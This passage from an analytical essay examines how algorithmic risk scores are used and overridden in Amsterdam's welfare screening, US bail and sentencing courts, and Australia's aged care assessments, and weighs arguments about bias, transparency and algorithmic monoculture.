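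De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months of testing. This was a reasonable request. The city could have let caseworkers make the decisions while the model scored the same applications in the background, which wouldn't have risked more needless investigations. But Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased.

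Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. They are right that the caseworkers would also have failed the condition that ended Smart Check, since no method of choosing whom to investigate is certain not to discriminate.

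Still, even without any finding of bias, the pilot gave the city a good reason to stop using the model in its current form, because the model had led to more investigations without choosing them better. The case for returning permanently to caseworkers is much weaker, because the city never ran the comparison that could have settled the question.

### The people who opposed it from the start

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk, and to the lack of democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and other variables but continued the project. De Koning thinks the council would never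 have supported the idea, because its members feared another scandal.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, wasn't surprised by the result. She told journalists that caseworkers did discriminate and that the council had always said so. The council's members wanted the city to focus on low benefits, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of applicants.

De Zwart made a similar argument in November 2023, when he advised the city to stop. He thought the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot supported his point about usefulness. His point about risk would apply to almost any way of judging people by patterns in past cases, including a caseworker's reliance on experience, unless automation itself makes unequal treatment worse.

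Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected to how the city had made the decision. Councillors learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after officials had worked on it for years. She thought that questions such as when profiling is justified were political, and that completing a checklist could not settle them. Choosing a fairness definition in advance doesn't solve this problem if elected representatives hear about the choice only afterwards.

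### What Amsterdam does now

Caseworkers screen welfare applications again. Bodaar told reporters in March 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate applications. The Algorithm Register still listed Smart Check as out of use that September. Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. The city disbanded the Participation Council in 2024.

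In July 2026, a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, reported the Labour Inspectorate's finding that municipalities do not always use their discretion when handling welfare applications.

The city still uses other algorithms. In October 2023 its executive told the city's audit office that it was well aware of the risk of bias but opposed a ban (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025 the city has used software that identifies which of residents' requests for tax relief qualify, although an employee still makes each decision (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). It also designed a tool that retrieves welfare recipients' income data so they no longer have to fill in a paper declaration (Algorithm Register).

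These tools make it easier for people to receive money or services, so their errors do a different kind of harm. If the tax relief tool misses someone, that person may lose out on the relief or have to wait for an employee to notice. De Zwart had suggested going further and building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply for it.

Even a tool built to help people can put them at risk if other officials can use what it reveals. Since 2022 the national benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. In May 2025 the national audit office found serious flaws and warned that colleagues who investigate abuse could also read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's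 *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

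## American courts and Australian aged care: who may overrule the score

Amsterdam treated Smart Check and its caseworkers as alternatives. Most American courts that use a risk score combine it with human judgment, by showing it to a judge who is free to ignore it. Australia's government, by contrast, stopped assessors in November 2025 from changing the level of home support that its software assigns to an older person.

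The argument for letting people override software is that a judge may notice something the record leaves out, as in Harris County. But overrides only help if judges mostly make them when the score is wrong. Random overrides add errors, and overriding more readily for one group can make decisions unfair even when the score is even-handed.

### Judges with scores in Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. After allowing for different trends in different regions,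 Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003 to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. As in Kentucky, the score's influence declined over time.

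According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict the Virginia judges' departures from the score. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, whereas Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

The leniency based on age went mostly to young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old will therefore keep overriding the score even when it is right about the risk. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the score measures only risk. Race can't justify a different sentence in this way. The longer sentences for Black defendants could reflect facts missing from the data, but bias among judges would also produce them.

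Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the simulation is only a rough guide. Still, the legislature had wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, and the judges' discretion seems to have prevented some of that reduction.

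### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Kentucky, the effect of the score is hard to separate from everything else that changed at the time. Kosuke Imai and co-authors avoided this problem with the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which New Jersey also uses, in 1,891 cases.

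A trial like this also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and shows the judge a score for only one of them:

| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 138 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 582 |
| Detained, but would not have reoffended | ? | ? |

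Nobody knows how many people in either group were detained needlessly, so we can't fill in the last row. But apart from chance differences, the two groups contain the same number of people who would not reoffend. Since 22 more of these people went free in the second group, the score must have prevented 22 needless detentions.

In the real trial, seeing the score did not significantly change judges' false positive or false negative rates for reoffending, either overall or by race or gender. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they would have made many of the same decisions without it.

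Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems right, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 945 cases in each half and an outcome that occurs in about 30% of them, the margin of error for the difference is about four percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a true improvement of three points, which would affect 30 people in every 1,000. Its estimates for each race or gender are even less precise.

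Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen it. The recommendations were wrong more often, and following them would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. On this evidence, Dane County was better off with judges who were free to disregard the tool.

Part of the problem may be the threshold for recommending cash bail. The PSA produces scores, and local officials decide which scores lead to that recommendation. If the recommendations are too harsh, the county can change the threshold, which would be more reliable than hoping judges override the right ones.

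### How often an override improves on the score

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 62 bail judges whose cases were randomly assigned, so they could estimate the missing outcomes from differences in leniency, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York. They then compared the results of each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have achieved.

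About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the case reports, which contained details that the algorithm didn't use, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and a pretrial officer's recommendation. These details helped predict the decisions of the better judges, but not the worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

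This suggests that some judges notice things that a score misses. Before letting only those judges override the score, a court would have to check that they still did better in later cases, because 10% of 62 is about six people, and a few of the 62 judges will look good by luck. It might be simpler to add the useful details to the score, since every defendant would then benefit from them, not only those who came before a perceptive judge.

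The Dane County and Angelova results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different courts and different recommendations. Judges will find it easier to improve on a tool that recommends cash bail too readily.

### How much the score changes overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that, overall, risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The most favourable evidence in their review is a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and co-authors, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but many defendants would disagree about the first, since it means that a court that jailed half its defendants would jail 39% with a tool. A better reason to doubt the findings is that more than half of the studies had a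 serious risk of bias.

Laboratory experiments also find that people make limited use of an algorithm's advice. In one by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing its recommendation. In another, by Green and Chen, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

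Many lawyers have worried about the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people defer to software when they should use their own judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of it among judges so far. This may not hold for officials with less independence, such as benefits officers whose managers track how often they override the software.

### How a fair score can lead to unfair decisions

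If people often override a score, testing the score for fairness doesn't show whether the decisions are fair. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 300 people in each group would miss court. The tool flags 250 people in each group, 180 of them correctly. Its selection rates, error rates and predictive values are the same for both groups.

Now suppose a judge detains only flagged people, but releases 40% of those in group A and 10% of those in group B. The judge has no special insight, so these releases are random with respect to who would miss court:

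| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 250 | 250 |
| Detained by the judge | 150 | 225 |
| False positive rate | 6% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 64% | 46% |
| Predictive value of detention | 72% | 72% |

Among people who would have come to court, those in group B are now one and a half times as likely to be detained as those in group A. Someone who tested only the tool would not find a problem, and neither would someone who tested only the predictive value of the judge's decisions.

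Overrides can also reduce racial disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child abuse hotline see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors (2022) studied four years of these decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children's investigation rates, which the workers reduced to 9%. In interviews, the workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for information the algorithm lacked. The study shows that discretion needn't work against the group that the score disadvantages, although a smaller disparity in investigation rates doesn't show that the workers chose the right families.

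A tool's fairness can be lost even when nobody overrides it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) considers what happens when designers hide a characteristic such as gender from the software, but the person who reads the prediction can see it.

In their simplest model, an evaluator predicts an outcome such as a test-taker's maths result. The evaluator initially believes that women's results differ from men's by *δ*, while the true difference is *Δ*. The software reports the average result of *n* similar people from past data, half of them women.

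If the software averages men and women together, the evaluator learns how well people like this do in general, but nothing about the difference between the sexes. The evaluator's predictions for women and men therefore still differ by *δ*, exactly as they would without any software. If the software reports a separate average for each sex, the expected difference becomes:

(*σ*² × *δ* + ½*n* × *τ*² × *Δ*) / (*σ*² + ½*n* × *τ*²)

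Here *σ*² is the variance of individual results and *τ*² measures how unsure the evaluator is about the initial belief. This is a weighted average of the belief and the truth, and the truth gets more weight when there are more data or the evaluator is less certain of that belief.

Suppose women actually score 2 points higher than men, but the evaluator thinks they score 4 points lower. Let *σ*² be 100, *τ*² be 4 and *n* be 200. The evaluator still predicts that women will do 4 points worse with the combined average, but 0.8 points better with separate averages. So hiding gender removes the gap if the software decides, but leaves the evaluator's prejudice intact if a person does.

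Gillis and colleagues tested this by paying people to estimate test-takers' maths results from their age, gender and education, and from the average result of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants predicted that women would do worse than men overall, although women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the predicted difference was indistinguishable from zero.

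The experiment supports the practical lesson better than it supports the exact model. Participants did not generally rate a woman below a man with a similar profile, but they seem to have misunderstood how education and age relate to maths ability for each gender. The results were preliminary, and guessing maths scores in a lab is very different from sentencing someone. Even so, leaving nationality out of a tool like Smart Check can't remove the beliefs of an employee who reads a flagged application and sees the applicant's name.

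### Australia removes the override

Support at Home is an Australian government programme that funds help such as nursing, physiotherapy and cleaning for older people who live at home. It began on 1 November 2025. An assessor visits the older person and enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One of the tool's algorithms then assigns the person to a funding level, and another rates how urgently they need support.

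The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, meaning it follows fixed instructions. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts had estimated how much support people would need based on their answers. The algorithm's target was therefore expert opinion about need. Nobody has studied how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

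The IAT is harder to check than a bail score because courts can record whether a released defendant appears, but no record shows how much help an older person actually needed. A false negative here is a person who gets less support than they need, and two competent clinicians may disagree about who that is.

Open Forum also argues that the IAT combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. But we can't work out how often the result is wrong from the number of instruments alone, because a single error may not change the funding level and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

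In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the assessors' override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Officials were still discussing the override shortly before the launch. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email of 14 October 2025, marked high importance, with the subject "Dot points on override".

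According to HelloCare (2026), the aged care consultant Lynda Henderson, who had advised on the tool's design as part of a working group, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they couldn't overrule the algorithm, and was told, in effect, that they were there to run it.

### Consistency, and how much of it the algorithm provides

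The health department argues that standardisation is a way to distribute limited aged care funding consistently and equitably. The evidence from American courts partly supports this argument. Harris County's magistrates agreed much less often with one another than with themselves, and most of the judges in Angelova's study got worse results by overriding the algorithm. If assessors are like them, two people with the same needs could get very different amounts of help depending on who assesses them.

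The algorithm standardises only the last step. An assessor still has to decide whether someone who can wash but is frightened of falling in the shower "needs help" with washing. Two assessors can answer differently, and the software will turn their answers into different funding levels. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong and can't change it also has a reason to adjust the answers until the software produces the result they think is right, which would be an unrecorded override.

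A rule can also be consistent but unfair, for example if it underestimates the needs of everyone with a rare disease. Motor neurone disease can progress quickly, so a person's answers today may understate what they will need in a few months. The government has since introduced a special arrangement for people with this disease. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, took this as an admission of failure, saying, "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't". That goes too far, because a rule can work for most people and fail badly for a few, who are hard to identify in advance.

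### What the complaints show

The number of people challenging their results has grown sharply. Officials told a Senate hearing that the department had received 989 requests to review IAT decisions in the first five months, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt. There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25.

Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and fewer than one in a thousand led to a request. If they kept working at that pace, about 1.2% of assessments led to a request in the first five months of the new system. That is a large increase, but the programme itself was new, so some people may have objected to changes unrelated to the missing override.

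Aged Care Guide reports how 541 requests ended:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. People who think they have a strong case are more likely to ask for a review and see it through, so we can't infer that 59% of all the algorithm's results are wrong. The figures also don't distinguish between mistakes in assessors' answers and mistakes in the algorithm. If an assessor ticked the wrong box, an override might have helped, but so would rechecking the form.

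Other evidence has similar limits. Ageing Australia, which represents aged care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but providers earn more when clients have more funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network counted hundreds of complaints. These cases show that the tool can fail, but they don't establish how often.

The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of 4 under the old system, and after reassessment the algorithm assigned level 3 of 8. The petitioner says the new level pays for a fraction of the earlier support and the couple can't afford to make up the difference.

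Asking for a fresh assessment may not help someone in this position much. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and said human oversight was essential to protect older people.

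The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal power to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public couldn't tell how answers led to results. The Ombudsman considered the tool a "technological black box" unless it was made more transparent.

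The report also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly told hundreds of thousands of Australians they owed welfare debts. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to make the rules and algorithms public. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

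The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks earlier. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. Reproducing a result is a good test of transparency, because a general description of an algorithm doesn't help someone understand why they got level 3 and not level 4.

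The two sides also disagreed about whether the department had tested the tool. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and said the assessments from 2024–25 had led it to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. Testing questions when a person can correct the result also differs from testing an algorithm whose result is final.

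However, the Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. So the report is strong evidence that the department treated people unfairly in its procedures, but it doesn't show that assessors would have chosen better levels. Its findings are consistent with the algorithm being more accurate than the people it overrules.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) likewise listed flaws in the IAT among the programme's problems, along with long waits, higher prices and the way co-payments are structured. Restoring the override would let assessors move someone to a higher level, but it wouldn't shorten the waits, lower prices or change the co-payments.

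### An override that only goes up

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens co-sponsored the bill with the opposition Coalition and Pocock. The bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believe the IAT has *underestimated* a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a backdated reassessment.

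The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government is blocking it, according to the petition. It had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no power to replace a result.

A one-way override resembles England's 2020 rule for exam grades, which let pupils keep whichever grade was higher. Nobody loses directly, which makes it popular. But if the budget is fixed, extra support for one person means others wait longer or get less. Assessors meet the person they are assessing but not the others waiting for support, so they would probably be generous, as teachers were. If the government paid for the higher levels of support, this objection would mostly disappear.

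The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

Limiting human judgement to exceptional cases is a reasonable compromise if officials can recognise those cases. But a case is often unusual because of something the form doesn't cover, so the software may score it as ordinary. Somebody then has to notice and ask for a review, which is more likely when the person has a determined relative or a professional advocate.

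### What would settle the question

Discretion can rescue unusual cases and create unequal treatment at the same time. Suppose the IAT assesses 1,000 older people who have a relative with them and 1,000 who are alone, and puts 100 people in each group on too low a level. The government then restores the override, and assessors respond more to people whose relatives speak up for them:

| | With a relative | Alone |
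|---|---|---|
| On too low a level before overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly raised by assessors | 60 | 20 |
| Unnecessarily raised by assessors | 30 | 10 |
| On too low a level after overrides | 40 | 80 |

Both groups have fewer people with too little support, but a gap has opened between them. If the government pays for these 120 increases by making everyone wait longer, some people who live alone could end up worse off than under the algorithm.

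To find out whether Australia's assessors would do more good than harm, the department could start by asking them to record their own choice of level before they see the algorithm's answer. This would cost little, wouldn't affect anyone's funding, and would show how often assessors disagree with the software, in which direction, and for whom.

It wouldn't show whether the assessor or the algorithm was right. A panel of clinicians could test that by reassessing a random sample of people without knowing what either had chosen. The sample has to include people whose results nobody questioned, because complaints don't reveal who quietly accepts too little help. Having two assessors visit some of the same homes would also show how much of the inconsistency comes from the answers.

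The best test would be to give a random half of assessors the power to override the score, then compare how many of the two groups' clients fall, go to hospital or move into residential care over the next year. The department would need to compare these outcomes on average and for people who live alone, speak little English or live in remote areas. It would also have to count the cost of the overrides, or the more generous group would look better only because it spent more.

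A judge could similarly write down a provisional decision before seeing the score, then record a reason for any override. The court could publish how often judges override high and low scores for each race. Defendants' later behaviour would be firmer evidence than a clinical panel's judgement, but only for those who are released.

Australia has commissioned an independent review of both IAT algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could also ask for the records from 2024–25. If these include the level a human assessor chose for each person, running the current algorithm on the same answers would show whose support it would have cut.

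## The case for removing algorithms, and the replies

Australia's Ombudsman wanted to keep the software and let people correct it. Other critics would withdraw software even if it made no more mistakes than the staff it replaced. Their arguments support different kinds of removal. An agency can hand the decision back to its staff, stop making the decision altogether, or replace the software with a simple rule or a lottery.

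### Whether to act on predictions about individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine a state called West Dakota that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Anyone who passes a driving test gets a licence, provided a model predicts they are unlikely to crash. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict crashes, so the model disadvantages poorer teenagers. Families move house to improve their scores, and rejected applicants can't find out why they failed. Wang and colleagues think we would reject this scheme at once, and that we accept similar ones in courts and hiring only because we are used to them.

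They object to a specific practice, which they call predictive optimization: using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding about that person on the strength of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight systems to study closely, including COMPAS and the hospital tool that predicted spending. They found full or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. Most of these flaws also affect people:

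| Flaw | Example | Does it affect human deciders? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting high bail because of predicted reoffending can make reoffending more likely | Yes |
| The target differs from the goal | Predicting the cost of care instead of the need for it | Partly, since people can pursue goals that nobody records |
| New cases differ from the training data | Violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common in some places that use the PSA as in the data behind it | Partly, since people may notice the difference |
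| The future is hard to predict | A sepsis tool scored 63% on the ranking test, after its maker had claimed 76% to 83% | Yes |
| Results differ between groups | Critics found racial bias in a tool similar to the one Oregon withdrew | Yes |
| People can't contest the result | Dutch parents accused of benefit fraud had no effective appeal | Often, if officials give no reasons |
| People game the system | Applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the job advert | Yes, but recruiters differ in what impresses them |

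Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and they think social outcomes are hard to predict with or without machine learning. If it is wrong to jail people for what they might do, it is wrong whether the prediction comes from an algorithm or from a judge's intuition.

In a survey that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. New York's judges would not meet this standard either. Arnold and colleagues estimate that the judges began detaining people at about a 60% risk of any misconduct,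 even a missed court date.

The objection is stronger where software introduces prediction into a decision that used to rest on something else. For example, a driving test assesses how someone drives today, and an exam assesses what a pupil wrote. A minimum driving age rests partly on a prediction, because young drivers crash more often. But it treats all 15-year-olds alike, and they know when it will stop applying to them.

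Wang and colleagues want developers to prove that each system avoids the seven flaws, so that critics don't have to prove harm every time. They would demand more of governments than of private firms, and more of systems that impose burdens, such as detention, than of those that offer opportunities. In the 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that it fails on its own terms. This claim is easier to defend because it only requires showing that the tools don't deliver what their developers promise.

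They also concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if no available alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its flaws without causing other serious harm. So even this argument depends on comparing the software with what would replace it.

### Whether software carries past bias forward

If a university trains software on its past admissions decisions, the software learns the mistakes in them. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) points out that if staff consistently undervalued women, the software probably will too. Training on outcomes instead of past decisions doesn't necessarily help, since models trained on arrest records and hospital bills have also been biased. The problem can also last longer with software, because prejudiced staff eventually retire, while a model keeps applying the standards it learned until somebody retrains it.

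People also inherit past bias, from colleagues and from the same records. The best places to test whether software makes things worse are lenders and agencies that switched from people to software. The largest such test had an encouraging result.

During the pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program provided about $800 billion in loans to small businesses through private lenders. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the program in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) because it removes the usual explanations for racial gaps in lending. The government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders faced no credit risk. It also fixed the size of each loan at two and a half times the firm's monthly payroll. But applications far exceeded what lenders could process, and the government let lenders decide whom to serve first.

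The researchers estimated owners' race from their names and locations, roughly the information a loan officer could see. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of the loans from small banks, which did much of the work by hand, and 6.2% of those from the four largest banks. They received 26.5% of the loans from fintech lenders, which process applications automatically.

Much of this difference reflected loan size, location and other characteristics rather than prejudice. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to get their loan from a fintech lender, but only 12 points more likely after allowing for these characteristics. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on loans of up to $350,000, so a $350,000 loan brought in $17,500, while the median fintech loan of about $15,300 brought in less than $800. A bank that processed each application by hand had good reason to start with the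 large loans. Black-owned firms tended to need small loans, which automation made worth processing.

Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of automation. Some small banks handed their paperwork to a software provider partway through the programme. Before that, 4.4% of their loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised this share by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for the firms' characteristics.

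The other comparison used about 280,000 completed applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent almost at random to banks and fintech lenders. Fintech lenders approved Black-owned firms as often as others, but conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to approve them. Black-owned firms whose applications went to conventional lenders were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up without a loan from any lender. Automation made a bigger difference in places with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by Google searches and tests of bias, which suggests that staff had been discriminating.

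This is strong evidence that automation can reduce bias, but a weak defence of risk scores. The software checked documents such as payroll records rather than predicting who would repay, so it had no biased target to learn from. Ordinary lending requires that prediction. The estimates of race are also imperfect, although the results held for borrowers who had reported their race. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which supplied some of the data and processes financial documents for lenders, and another is an unpaid contractor there.

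The evidence fits a narrower version of the argument. A model trained on biased records can spread their bias, as the hospital tool did, but software that takes routine choices away from biased staff can reduce bias.

### Whether one model repeats its errors everywhere

Someone wrongly rejected by one recruiter can apply elsewhere, and the next recruiter may see what the first one missed. If every employer uses the same software, the second application fails for the same reason as the first. The software could meet all the usual fairness criteria and still reject this person everywhere, because those criteria only compare groups.

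*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first large-scale evidence of this from software that employers use. It follows the same applicants across several employers that bought screening models from pymetrics. An applicant would have to apply for 25 jobs to bring the chance of rejection by every employer below 0.1%, compared with ten if employers decided independently.

If it takes ten independent applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to roughly 0.1%, each one cuts that chance by about half, because 0.5¹⁰ is roughly 0.1%. If it takes 25, each one cuts it by only about a quarter, because 0.75²⁵ is just under 0.1%.

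However, real recruiters' decisions aren't independent either, because they read the same CV, and the same gap in employment may put many of them off. The comparison with independent decisions therefore doesn't show how many applications someone would need if people screened them. Some cases are also hard for both people and models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that dermatologists' errors partly predicted which cases deployed models got wrong together.

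Shared software can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms sharing an algorithm can hire worse people overall than if each used its own recruiters, even when the algorithm is more accurate than those recruiters. In a simplified example, three candidates, Ana, Ben and Carl, are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either of two firms. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires its favourite remaining candidate. A recruiter ranks the three correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise ranks Ben first, Carl second and Ana last. The algorithm makes the same mistake 6% of the time.

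| | Two independent recruiters | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single ranking is wrong | 20% | 6% |
| Chance that neither firm hires Ana | 4% | 6% |
| Average total value of the two hires | 14.6 | 14.4 |

With separate recruiters, both firms overlook Ana only if both recruiters make the mistake, which happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. With the shared algorithm, one mistake is enough for both firms to overlook her. Yet each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. A firm that switches alone raises the average value of its hire from 7.3 to about 7.8. The other firm's average falls to about 7.1, and it can raise that to 7.2 by switching too, which leaves both firms slightly worse off than when they started.

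The result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than people. If the algorithm overlooked Ana less than 4% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it. The result also depends on recruiters making different mistakes. If the second recruiter repeated the first one's mistake more than 30% of the time, perhaps because they shared a prejudice, the two of them would overlook Ana more often than the algorithm does.

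*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises another objection. If firms have a fixed number of vacancies, using varied methods instead of a shared ranking would change who misses out, but not how many people do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, although it leaves open whether other models would show one.

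But it matters a great deal whether the same people miss out every time. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 one-year contracts, five years in a row. If all employers use the same ranking every year, the same ten people are unemployed for all five years. If the rankings vary at random, ten people still miss out each year, but any one person's chance of missing out all five times is 1 in 100,000.

This is a good reason to want variety in hiring and lending, where people get several chances. Employers could get it by going back to human recruiters. Alternatively, a software company could train several equally accurate models and pick one at random for each application, so that someone wrongly rejected by one model still has a chance with the others. The argument is weaker for bail, where a defendant usually can't try another judge, so variety mostly changes who is unlucky, as it did among Harris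 County's magistrates.

### Whether people can weigh the particular case and answer for it

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, question the habit of defending software by pointing out how badly people decide. They accept that people are often biased, impulsive and inconsistent, but argue that software makes a different kind of decision rather than a less flawed version of the same one. It favours whatever can be quantified and leaves out emotion and moral judgement, which they consider essential to decisions about people's lives. They are also sceptical of combining human judgement with software. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use COMPAS in sentencing, it reasoned that the score gave the judge "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi reply that adding a number can push the harder moral questions aside.

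Part of the case for human discretion can be tested, and the evidence from courts is mostly against it. Discretion helped in some cases, but most of the judges in Angelova and co-authors' study did worse when they departed from the algorithm. However, the study measures how well judges predict, so it doesn't show whether they are merciful in the right cases.

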